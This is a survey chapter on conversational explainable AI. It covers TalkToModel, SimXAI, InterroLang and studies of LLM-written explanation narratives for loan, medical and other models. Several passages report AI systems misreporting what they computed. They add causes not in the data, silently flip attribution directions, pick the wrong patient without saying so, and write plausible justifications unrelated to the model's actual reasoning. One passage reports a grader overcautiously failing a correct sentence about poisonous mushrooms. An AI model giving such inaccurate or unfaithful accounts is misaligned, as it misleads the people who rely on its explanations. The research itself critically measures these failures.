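An example in the paper shows why follow-ups matter. X-Agent tells a 39-year-old that a higher predicted income would require being at least 66.3 years old and self-employed. The user replies that this is hard and asks about changing only the occupation, and X-Agent suggests tech support. The first reply is correct but useless as advice, and the user can fix that only by asking again.

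A list of whole questions is also limited because it needs a separate entry whenever a detail changes. For example, "Which two inputs matter most for refused applicants over 60?" would need a different entry from the same question about applicants under 30.

### How TalkToModel builds a command

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, avoided this limit with a system that assembles an answer from parts. TalkToModel translates each message into a command in a small programming language, runs the command and puts the results into a reply. It works with models that sort the rows of a table into classes, such as approved and refused.

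A *grammar* defines which commands are valid. Its two dozen operations include `filter`, which selects a group of cases; `change`, which alters an input; `predict`, which runs the model; `explain`, which computes an attribution; `cfe`, which finds counterfactuals; and `mistakes`, which looks for patterns in the model's errors. If the bank installed TalkToModel, "Which two inputs matter most for people who earn under 45?" would become something like `filter income less than 45 and topk 2`. The commands resemble English because language models translate more accurately into text that is close to ordinary language. Slack and colleagues found that the grammar could express 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank.

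The grammar adapts to each dataset, so at the bank it would accept "income" and "debt ratio" as inputs but not "blood pressure". To teach the system the translation, the researchers wrote 687 templates, each pairing a question with its command and leaving blanks for things like input names and values. One begins "Explain the predictions on data with", followed by blanks for an input and a number. Filling the blanks from a new dataset typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 synthetic training pairs, which the researchers used to train T5, a language model from Google.

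A language model writes a command piece by piece, and one wrong piece can stop the command from running. TalkToModel therefore uses *guided decoding*, which sets the probability of any piece that would break the grammar to zero. After `filter income`, for example, T5 can write `less than` but not the name of another input.

For follow-up questions, the grammar has operations that retrieve information from earlier in the conversation. If the next message is "What if they had no missed payments?", its command contains `previous filter`, which identifies "they" by retrieving the condition that income is below 45. If the earlier command also contained `previous filter`, the software goes back further until it has collected all the conditions. Another operation, `previous operation`, retrieves what to show when a message leaves it out, as in "Now show me for people predicted incorrectly".

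To test the translation, the researchers wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, had online workers reword them and removed the poor rewordings. The largest T5 model produced exactly the right command for 63.5 percent of the questions about loans, 66.4 percent about reoffending and 76.8 percent about diabetes. On questions that required a combination of operations missing from the training pairs, accuracy fell to between 24 and 51 percent.

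Guided decoding also makes these mistakes harder to see, because it ensures that the command will run but not that it matches what the user meant. A misread question therefore produces a normal-looking answer to a different question instead of an error message.

### Choosing the attribution

LIME and SHAP can rank the inputs differently for the same case. TalkToModel chooses between them automatically, unless the user asks for one by name, by testing which ranking better predicts how the model responds to small changes. It adds random noise to some of the inputs and measures how far the output moves:

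fudge score = average of |f(x) − f(x + noise)|

Here f is the model, x is the case and the noise affects only the chosen inputs. The software averages over 10,000 random draws. For each ranking, it computes this score for the top input alone, then for the top two together, and so on up to half of all the inputs, and adds the results. It selects the ranking with the highest total. If two totals are nearly equal, it selects the attribution that changes less when the case changes slightly.

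This test is reasonable, but it assumes one meaning of "counted most". The bank's applicant has two faithful lists of reasons, one starting with missed payments and the other with income. If the noise changes each input by one unit on average, the score moves by 8 points for missed payments but only half a point for income, so the rule would always pick the list that starts with missed payments. Shanklin and colleagues' approach would favour the other list. The choice could also depend on units. If the bank recorded income in hundreds of thousands, one unit would move the score by 50 points and the rule would pick the list that starts with income, unless the bank had put all the inputs on a common scale.

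Slack and colleagues report that their selected attributions scored better than LIME or SHAP alone in nearly all of their comparisons. But those comparisons also changed inputs and measured how much the output changed, so they used much the same criterion as the selection rule.

Finally, TalkToModel fills in a template for each operation and joins the pieces into a reply. Templates keep a language model from inventing results. They also repeat the conditions, as in "For the model's predictions on data with age greater than 30.0", so the user can notice if the software has picked the wrong group.

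### What the user study tested

The researchers compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that offers similar analyses through tabs, charts and sliders. They recruited 13 machine-learning practitioners and 45 healthcare workers, 43 of whom knew nothing about machine learning or had only read about it online. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard, and could choose "Could not determine".

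| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions completed | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Healthcare workers: completed questions answered correctly | 91.8% | 66.1% |
| Practitioners: questions completed | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Practitioners: completed questions answered correctly | 100% | 62.5% |
| Median time per question, both groups | 76.3 seconds | 158.8 seconds |

The healthcare workers answered about 79 percent of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49 percent with the dashboard, counting questions they gave up on as wrong. Almost half of their mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about which inputs mattered most for one patient. To answer these on the dashboard, they had to find the right tab, select an explanation for the right patient and rank the inputs, whereas with TalkToModel they could ask the question directly.

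All the questions were about facts that the tools could retrieve, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for the model's prediction about a particular patient, or how many people with diabetes the model had classified as not having it. The study is good evidence that conversation makes it easier to find information about a model. It did not test whether people make better decisions with that information, because nobody had to decide whether to believe a prediction or what to do about a patient.

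### From tables to text

TalkToModel works with data in columns, not free text. *INTERROLANG*, by Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, adapts its design to small language models that classify text, including one that flags offensive tweets. These models output a label and cannot chat. *INTERROLANG* adds operations that show which words most affected the label, rewrite a text to change its label, or find similar texts in the data.

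InterroLang uses one component to identify the operation and another to pick out details such as the number of the text, instead of having a single model write the whole command. On questions from study participants, this approach was right 79 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 67 to 73 percent for a larger language model given worked examples in its prompt.

The system also accepts requests such as "In natural language, why is this text hateful?" Separate language models write the reply in advance from the text and its label, without information about how the classifier chose that label, so the reply is a justification. If a user asks which words were most important, the system gives an attribution computed from the classifier itself. Users may not realize that only this second answer is based on how the classifier works.

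In a study with 10 students, 62.5 percent of the helpfulness ratings for the justifications were positive, compared with about 42 percent for the word attributions. In another test, people who had seen a justification guessed the classifier's label correctly 95 percent of the time, the best result for any operation. That test had only six participants, and four of them had co-written the paper.

### Language models that call the tools

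Feldhus and colleagues suggested turning the operations into functions that a language model could call on its own. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this. A general-purpose language model is given a list of functions with descriptions, and it responds to a message by naming a function and its inputs. Ordinary software then does the calculation. This removes the need for a grammar and thousands of training pairs. It also addresses a problem described in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026), which is that before users get any explanation, they face the question of which technique suits what they want to know.

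*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), a study of loan decisions, uses GPT-4 to direct users' questions to a fixed set of explanation methods. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) lists 12 functions, including ones that find similar cases or recompute a prediction after a change. *Explainability Assistant* (2026) applies the same design to models of energy consumption.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SimXAI*, replaced the lookup used in X-Agent, which the same lead author had built. SimXAI has 11 functions that closely follow the question bank. If the bank used it, "and if I'd missed only one?" would lead to these steps:

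1. The language model reads the message together with the earlier conversation and decides that it needs a function.
2. It chooses the "what if" function, which requires a full set of inputs for the applicant.
3. The message supplies only the number of missed payments, so the model looks for the income and debt ratio earlier in the conversation. If they aren't there, it asks for them.
4. The bank's software runs the formula and returns 38.
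5. The language model writes a reply based on that number.

SimXAI chose the right function for 86 to 96 percent of the test questions. This figure doesn't measure whether the function's inputs were right, so it isn't comparable with TalkToModel's, which counts only perfect commands as correct. The tests of longer conversations were small, with 26 to 40 questions each.

Nguyen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a user study by replacing the conversational part of TalkToModel with SimXAI and keeping the same diabetes model and explanations. Thirty people without specialist knowledge answered 92.1 percent of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0 percent with the original. They also needed half as many messages per correct answer with SimXAI. TalkToModel did much worse here than in its own study, perhaps because some questions required several turns. Each team tested its own system,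 and this study again tested only whether people could find facts about a model.

In the newer design, the language model can misstate a result when it writes the reply. Between 6 and 9 percent of SimXAI's test replies were not fully faithful to what the function had returned. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, prevent this by never passing the results to the language model. In their version of the Explainability Assistant, which explains a heart disease classifier, the model names the functions and writes a sentence about what it is going to do. Templates then present the results. This also keeps patient records from the company that runs the language model. But the model cannot detect an odd result or a call to the wrong function.

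### Answers to a different question

Some questions have several correct answers, depending on how they are read. If the refused applicant asks "Was it my debts?", an attribution gives "partly", because debts account for 4 of the 21 points that separate the applicant from the average. A counterfactual gives "no", because without debts the applicant would have scored only 44 and still been refused. If the applicant only wants to know whether the bank counts debts at all, the answer is "yes". A system that doesn't say which reading it chose can mislead the applicant even if its answer is true.

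Other questions lack a necessary detail. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 messages, many of which were deliberately awkward, to their heart disease system. Stronger models were available by late 2026 and may do better.

| Type of message | Number | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, complete request | 98 | 70% | 95% |
| Necessary detail missing | 34 | 50% | 91% |
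| Conflicts with the earlier conversation | 15 | 13% | 87% |
| Asks for something the system can't do | 25 | 64% | 92% |

When a message didn't say which patient it concerned, some models chose patient 0 or patient 1 without telling the user. The templates would then have shown accurate results about the wrong person. The models that scored worst on conflicting messages did well on simple requests, so a test with only clear questions would have missed the problem.

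Some questions have no method that can answer them. The applicant might ask why the bank ignores twelve years of rent paid on time. While building X-Agent, Nguyen and colleagues found no suitable method for questions about why a model does or does not use certain data. The people who designed the model know the reason, just as doctors knew the reason for MYCIN's rule about tetracycline. X-Agent responds to such questions with the template it uses when it can't match a question, which asks the user to rephrase or ask something else. The applicant could keep rewording a clear question without learning that the system cannot answer it.

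Tool-calling models more often err by being too helpful. When users asked about treatment or prognosis, some of the models that Barbu and colleagues tested called one explanation function after another for that patient. An attribution can show that blood pressure raised the predicted risk, but not whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would help. The best model declined to answer and offered to do something the system supported.

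It can also be unclear which model a question refers to. In a small user study with the same system, when asked to describe the model behind the predictions, one of the five participants named the language model that ran the chat instead of the heart disease classifier. But four of the five used the chat to correctly identify the input that mattered most for a particular patient, while on a dashboard all five gave the input that mattered most across all patients. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers had excluded another five people's responses during quality control.

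Users cannot always catch such errors by asking again. Nguyen and colleagues criticise ECHO, a similar system from 2025, for relying on people to keep trying until an answer satisfies them. People may stop at the first plausible answer, whether or not it is faithful.

A system can help users by stating which question it is answering, as MYCIN did when it expanded the single word WHY into a full sentence. The reply "Your debts played a small part" is too vague for the applicant to know which question it answers. "Your debts lowered your score by 4 points compared with the average applicant, but you would have been refused even without them" covers both likely meanings of the question, and an applicant who meant something else can tell and ask again.

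## Turning a computed explanation into sentences

When the refused applicant asks which inputs counted most, the bank's software can compute three numbers. Compared with the average applicant, missed payments account for −12 points, income for −5 and the debt ratio for −4. Turning these into a reply that the applicant can read takes four choices:

1. What to mention. A reply can easily cover three inputs, but a real credit model may have dozens. Many systems keep only the three or four with the largest attributions.
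2. What order to put it in. The usual order is by size, whether an input helped or hurt.
3. Which words to use for sizes and directions. Missed payments "lowered your score by 12 points", or they "seriously hurt your application".
4. What context to add. An income of 40,000 makes little sense as a reason unless the applicant also learns that the average is 50,000.

With a template, the designers make these choices in advance and the software fills in the numbers:

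> Your score was 30. The average applicant scores 51. Compared with the average applicant, you lost 12 points for your two missed payments, 5 for your income of 40,000, and 4 for your debt ratio of 35 percent.

A language model makes the choices while it writes. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) observes that current systems do little to separate selecting the evidence from wording it and checking it. From the same three numbers, a language model might produce this:

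> We couldn't approve your loan this time, mainly because you have missed two payments, *which suggests you have had trouble keeping up with your bills*. Your income of 40,000 is also below our average, *which leaves you less room for a new repayment*, and your debts take up a slightly larger share of your income than usual.

The italics mark two causes that are not in the numbers. The formula subtracts 8 points for each missed payment, whatever the reason. The applicant may have had plenty of money and missed two payments because the bills got lost during a move. "Slightly" is also doubtful, because the debt ratio had a small effect on the score but, at 35 percent, is well above the average of 25.

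The added causes make the second letter easier to follow, and they may be the bank's reasons for using these inputs. If so, they justify the formula, and the applicant cannot tell them apart from the explanation of the decision.

### Safe but stiff

The numbers in a template come straight from the computation, so a correctly written template cannot misreport them. TalkToModel uses templates for this reason. But someone has to write a phrase for every input and every kind of answer, and new ones for each new dataset. The resulting sentences are repetitive and often follow awkwardly from the user's question.

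One compromise is to fill in a template first and have a language model polish it. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *XAgent*, used Meta's Llama 2 to polish the template replies from their earlier prototype. They instructed the model to improve the language without adding or omitting information, and to leave anything in square brackets unchanged. Some results were still clumsy. For example, a request for the user's sex listed the two options before the instruction to choose one of "the following values". The paper reports no test of whether the polishing changed any facts.

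### Asking for a story

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave the language model much more freedom. They prompted GPT-4 with a description of the dataset and its inputs, an explanation of how SHAP works, the prediction, and a table of the person's inputs and attributions. They asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made this prediction. The story had to focus on the largest attributions, end with a summary and run to at most eight sentences.

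In one survey, 68 people played a bank employee and answered four kinds of questions about loan decisions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. Each question concerned a different applicant.

| Question | Story | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary fits this decision? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| How would changing two inputs affect the decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
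| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The prompt required a closing summary, which probably helped respondents with the first question, but they had to work out the answer to the second. They took about 11 percent longer with the stories. The survey is decent evidence that lay readers understand more from a story than from a SHAP chart, though the chart is a weak baseline if only a third of them could pick the right summary from it.

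A general audience of 66 people found the stories convincing in 93 percent of cases, and 36 data scientists did in 78 percent. These figures measure plausibility rather than accuracy. In the paper's own sample story, a refused loan applicant lives in "their own house", but the table of inputs lists the housing as rented.

Another survey suggests that a language model can write a convincing explanation without any information about what influenced the classifier. The researchers showed 82 people images that a classifier had mislabelled, asked them to write their own explanations, and then showed them GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was given a computed counterfactual, 75 percent of respondents found its explanation at least as convincing as their own. Without the counterfactual, and so without any information about what had influenced the classifier, the figure was still 67 percent.

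A language model can also add causes when it explains a counterfactual. The classifier had misclassified a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed the classification. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That may be right, but the computation showed only that the cloud mattered. Five of the data scientists objected to such assumptions, and one described the stories as "postulating beyond the facts".

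### Explingo's writer and grader

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores it, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Narrator receives each attribution as a short entry, such as "(Living area square feet, 2090.00, 16382.07)", with a note on how to read the entries and a sentence about what the model predicts. From this it writes that 2,090 square feet of living space raises a house's predicted price by about $16,400. Whoever sets up the system can add a few handwritten examples to show the style they want.

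The Grader scores a text on four measures. Accuracy is whether everything in the text is correct, completeness is whether it covers every input with its value and the direction of its effect, and fluency is how well it matches the style of the examples. GPT-4o scores each of these three measures five times, and the program averages the results. The fourth measure, conciseness, is a word count. If a text scores too low, the system can show the user an ordinary chart instead.

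At first the Grader failed accurate texts for leaving something out, and it often missed errors in which a text gave a feature's value correctly but got the direction of its effect wrong. A letter with this second kind of error would correctly give an applicant's debt ratio as 35 percent but say that it helped the application when it hurt it. The researchers added instructions to the prompt about both problems. The final version agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 texts and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. Because the researchers had adjusted the prompt on the same 50 texts, it would probably do worse on new ones.

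They then generated 2,197 texts with different numbers of examples in the prompt. The Grader's average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 4, include these:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five hand-written | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One hand-written, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

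The generated examples in the last row are texts that the Grader had already scored as perfectly accurate, complete and fluent. Including examples improved the style but lowered the accuracy scores, though part of that drop may be the Grader's error. One set of examples, about files that might contain malware, used phrases like "the larger file size". The Grader was not given typical file sizes, and in the two best settings it scored every text in this set zero for accuracy. It would presumably have the same problem with "below our average" in the bank's letter unless the bank supplied the average.

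The Grader also failed a correct sentence that described a mushroom as more likely to be poisonous because it had no odour and broad gills. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. They conclude that grading needs more work before anyone relies on it in high-risk settings.

### What readers can judge

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) compared templates with generated text. They took 20 snippets from real conversations about loan and diabetes predictions, in which the system had answered from templates. An OpenAI model wrote a second answer to each question, with instructions to use only the information in the prompt and invent nothing. Nine experts and 11 lay people rated both answers from 1 to 5.

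| | Experts: template | Experts: generated | Lay people: template | Lay people: generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.50 | 4.57 | 2.96 | 4.33 |
| Plausibility | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 4.19 | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups clearly preferred the generated answers on the first three measures, although the researchers admit that some of their templates were technical and unpolished. On factual correctness, experts rated the generated answers lower than the templates, while lay people rated them slightly higher. The fluent writing may have misled the lay people but not the experts.

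The data are too weak for that. The difference among lay people could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42). More seriously, the raters hardly agreed about correctness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay people, even among the three raters in each group who agreed most. Some ratings were also missing, partly because charts had failed to load.

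The result for attributions is more believable because the experts agreed somewhat more (alpha 0.295) and the generated answers' low score has a known cause. The experts rated the correctness of these answers about SHAP at 2.35, against 4.55 for the templates. The researchers had flipped the axis of their charts to make them easier for lay people, and the language model, unlike a template, sometimes went back to the usual reading, in which blue bars are negative, even though the prompt explained the change.

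*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested how adding text to technical charts affected people's reported understanding and trust. Its 128 participants saw seven charts, including one on credit risk, with and without a text that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image and some background on the model. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the prediction rose by 0.26. The gains were largest for people who seldom used explanation tools.

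Nobody tested whether the participants understood the models any better, for example by asking them to predict another output. The researchers acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Trust may also have risen because the researchers prompted the language model to present the explanation as decision support and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. According to the text beside a chart of a faulty circuit board, such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. A reader could trust the prediction more after reading this without understanding the model any better.

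Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found that a language model judge was worse at flagging unreliable energy forecasts when it also received a well-written generated explanation. Because the judge was not a person, the result only hints at how people would be affected.

### How often the text misreports the numbers

Since readers are poor judges of correctness, researchers have looked for a more mechanical check. In *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024), a language model reads the text without seeing the attributions and records the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each input. Ordinary code then compares these records with the original table. The check flagged all 60 texts generated from scrambled attributions and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

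They used it to test whether language models report attributions that make no sense. They reversed every direction in the table, so that a model might have to explain why scoring goals made a football team *less* likely to have the man of the match. Depending on the model, the language models changed 15 to 31 percent of the directions back to the sensible version in their text without saying so. This matters because implausible attributions can be a sign of a real fault. If an error made the bank's formula reward missed payments, the attributions would show it, but a letter from a language model might not.

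Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, made the largest of these measurements. Five language models each explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, using the three largest attributions in each case. The figures are the percentages that the texts got right:

| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
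|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

These are rates per input, and a letter usually has several. If each model's mistakes were independent, only about 36 percent of GPT-4o mini's letters would get all three directions right, compared with about 96 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, but a bank that sends many letters may well choose a small, cheap one.

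In 86 percent of the direction errors, the text presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common kind of error a *plausible falsehood*, meaning a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attributions. In their credit data, from 1970s Germany, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour. An applicant who read the opposite might open an account and lower their score.

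Some errors came from the choice of which attributions to include in the prompt. In a third of the cases about students, the three largest attributions all favoured the student, so the prompt contained no reason for the bad result. The two Mistral models then made reasons up. Students who had never failed a class were told that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Including the largest unfavourable attributions in the prompt might have given the models something true to report.

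The errors also affect some groups more than others. In the promotions data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the direction in 37 of 39 cases. More of the women had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important input right for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men. Hiding employees' sex from the model would not help, because the error depends on experience.

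### Rewriting until the check passes

The same check can help repair a text before anyone reads it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 texts from the language model DeepSeek-V3, about 30 of which contained an error. When the check found a mismatch, the program gave a language model the name of the input and whether its rank, direction or value was wrong. The model rewrote the text and the program checked it again. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the rewriting, 6 faulty texts remained after one round and 3 after two.

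More elaborate feedback did not help. When another language model summarised how to fix each error, 9 faulty texts remained. Adding another model to improve the flow lowered rank accuracy on four of the five datasets, perhaps because reordering sentences for readability also changes which reason seems most important.

The check makes mistakes, mostly by misreading correct texts. He and Martens had five language models fill in the form and took the majority answer, which improved the results for four of the five models they tried as writers. The check also favors vague texts because it counts a missing value as correct, so "several missed payments" would pass where "three missed payments" would fail.

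The check's main limitation is that it covers only what is in the table. The bank's second letter would pass because it has the right order, directions and values, even though it adds a claim about trouble with bills. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to catch unreasonable additions by using a language model to measure how improbable each one was. This worked on single sentences altered by hand, but not reliably on additions in whole generated texts. Even a reliable score would be of limited use, because a probable sentence such as "You have had trouble keeping up with your bills" may still be false of this applicant.

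### A correct report of a wrong explanation

All these error rates come from comparing the text with the attributions, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that they assume the attributions are right. But a computed explanation can misdescribe the model, and then even text that reports it perfectly will mislead the reader.

Suppose the bank changes its formula to deduct 8 points per missed payment for people who earn less than 45,000 and nothing for everyone else. If half of the similar cases that LIME uses have incomes above 45,000, and LIME weights them all equally, it will average the two rules and report a deduction of 4 points per missed payment, although the applicant, who earns 40,000, lost 8 for each.

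A letter stating that the two missed payments lowered the score by 8 points would match LIME's output exactly but would be false. A template and a language model would both produce this error, and both versions would pass the check on ranks, directions and values. To find the error, the bank has to rerun the formula without the missed payments, which raises the score by 16 points.

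## Models that write their own justifications

The bank could catch LIME's mistake because it had a number to compare with the formula, but a system that writes its own reasons provides no such number. Researchers began building these systems from neural networks around 2016, and several researchers openly aimed to justify the model's decisions rather than explain how the model worked.

### A bird with a red eye

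Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names the species of a bird in a photograph and gives a reason. The reason points to visible evidence, as in "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes", rather than describing the network, as in "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation". They chose visible evidence because it may be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

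An ordinary caption would not do, since a large bird with a white neck and a black back could also be an albatross. The sentence had to be true of the photograph and specific to the species. A classifier first picks one of 200 species. A second network receives the name of the species, along with numerical features that the classifier extracted from the photograph, and writes a sentence word by word. Its training minimises

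loss = relevance loss − λ × average reward

The relevance loss is the sum of −log p(next word | earlier words, image, species) over a sentence that a person wrote about the photograph, averaged over the training examples. It falls as the network gives higher probability to the person's words. The reward is p(species | generated sentence), the probability that another network assigns to the right species from the sentence alone. The number λ sets the weight of the reward. During training, the program samples sentences and makes those with a high reward more likely.

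For a bronzed cowbird, a plain captioning system wrote that the bird was nearly all black with a short pointy bill, which fits many species. The full system mentioned the red eye. Its sentences were closer to human descriptions than the captioning system's on CIDEr, a word-overlap measure that gives more weight to unusual phrases (56.7 against 42.0). Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78. A version that never received the photograph, and wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, was close behind at 2.92.

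People wrote the training sentences to describe birds, not to explain classifications, and the system put "This is a ... because" in front of a description. Neither part of the loss depends on why the classifier chose the species, so if the classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, the sentence could still give the red eye as the reason. When the researchers paired a picture of a cliff swallow with the name of the painted bunting, a colourful bird, the sentence included colours that were not in the picture. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a check that phrases such as "red eye" match something in the image, which can catch false statements about the bird but not about the classifier.

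### Pointing at the evidence

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) collected written justifications from people. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because.." for 18,030 photographs. For another dataset, they justified answers to questions about pictures, such as "Is this a healthy meal?"

The system first answers a question about an image. A second component then takes the image, the question and the answer, maps the relevant parts of the image, and uses the map to write a sentence justifying the answer. For one meal, the system answers "no", highlights a hot dog and mentions it in the justification. The component was trained on human-written reasons. Nobody marked regions in the training images, so it learned which regions to highlight only as a by-product of learning to write. When the answer was right, judges rated the generated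 reason at least as good as a human one in 45 percent of cases for question answering and 38 percent for activity recognition.

The answering part of the model has its own map, which it uses to choose the answer. Park and colleagues measured how well both maps correlated with regions that people had marked as evidence, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| | Questions | Activities |
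|---|---|---|
| Map used to choose the answer | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Map shown as the explanation | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The paper presents this as an improvement, and it is one for a person who wants to find the evidence. But the user sees the map that better matches the regions people marked, not the one the system used to answer. For activities, the answering map was almost unrelated to those regions, and the user would not find that out.

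In another test, people saw the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer, and guessed whether the system had been right. Explanations raised their accuracy from 57.5 to 70 percent for questions and from 51.5 to 80.5 percent for activities. The explanations probably helped because they fit whatever the system answered. For example, when it wrongly classified an activity as vacuuming, it pointed to a vacuum-like object and justified that answer. In normal use, people see the system's answer and don't know the correct one, so an explanation that fits a wrong answer could make it look well supported.

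### Reasons before and after the answer

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) uses pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If a man leans over a pickup truck, for example, it follows that he is touching a truck. Workers highlighted the important words in about 570,000 pairs and wrote a reason for each label.

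The researchers trained two designs on these reasons. In the first, the model picks the label and then writes a reason for it. Its training minimises 0.6 × the label error + 0.4 × the error in predicting the words of the human reason. In the second, one network writes a reason and a separate network chooses the label from that reason alone.

| | Correct labels | Correct reasons, where the label was right |
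|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Reason first | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The researchers graded the reasons for 100 test pairs by hand. Part of the difference comes from an attention mechanism, which helps a network give particular words more weight. Without it, the reason-first design scored 49.8 percent.

The reason-first design is plausibly faithful because the second network receives only the reason. Camburu and colleagues argue that this gives people more grounds to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. But the label may depend on the wording of the reason rather than its content. A network given only the human-written reasons could identify the label 97 percent of the time. In one example, the first network wrote that three firemen "putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. The sentence is garbled, but "doesn't imply"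 strongly suggests the label "neither", which was correct. The design also doesn't explain how the first network arrived at its reason.

### A frog that talks like a player

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed explaining a program's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and stated that the explanation need not reflect the program's actual decision process. They tested this on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. A program that learns such a game may choose each move because that move has the highest estimated future reward. Explaining the move that way would be faithful but would tell most players very little.

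For *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019), 60 people played the game and said aloud why they had made each move, which produced over 2,000 examples. From these, the model learns to translate a string of symbols for the board, the frog's position, its last move and its remaining lives into the player's explanation. One version receives only a 7-by-7 window around the frog, and the other receives the whole board. For the same move, the first wrote about avoiding nearby cars, while the second wrote "I moved right to be more centered" and added that this gave it more time to react.

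In a study with 128 people, both versions scored higher than reasons picked at random from the players' remarks, but lower than the best human reasons. The researchers concede that the random reasons are a weak baseline. In a second study, 48 people had more confidence in the agent that gave whole-board reasons, and 15 had more confidence in the one with the narrow view.

A program can learn to play *Frogger* well from the small window alone, so the more popular reasons could mention things that had no influence on its move. The moves in the videos came from human players, so participants rated their confidence in an agent based on reasons generated for moves it had not made. This does not undermine the finding about which reasons people like, since Ehsan and colleagues never claimed that the reasons were faithful. But such ratings do not test faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

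### What human reasons leave out

People wrote or spoke the training text for these systems while looking at a bird, a photograph, a pair of sentences or a game. They knew nothing about the model, so they could not describe how it worked. A model trained to imitate them learns what a person would say in that situation.

A model's justification can leave out what the model relied on to choose a label. Earlier research on the sentence pairs had found that a model could get 67 percent of the labels right without reading the first sentence, because words such as "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions. No worker would give "the second sentence contains 'nobody'" as a reason, so a model that relied on this shortcut would still learn to write a plausible reason about the content.

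Camburu and colleagues offer some reassurance. Given only the second sentence, their network got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 reasons, so the shortcut alone rarely produces a good reason. But a model that has both sentences could still use the shortcut for the label and the full text for the reason. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested whether a model's labels and reasons are at least linked, which is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it.

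The bank would have the same problem if it trained a model on its loan officers' old letters. If the officers often cited a short employment history, the model would learn to cite it too, even though the formula doesn't use employment history. Training on more letters would only make the model imitate the officers more closely.

The reasons people give for their own choices may not even be the real ones. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, discusses language models that explain people's choices and cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. Wang concludes that claims about the source of a decision need separate evidence.

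### Grounds that a person can check

*Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) reports that researchers who want to understand models tend to distrust the explanations models write for their own outputs, while researchers who study how people use computers often prefer these explanations because they are easy to understand.

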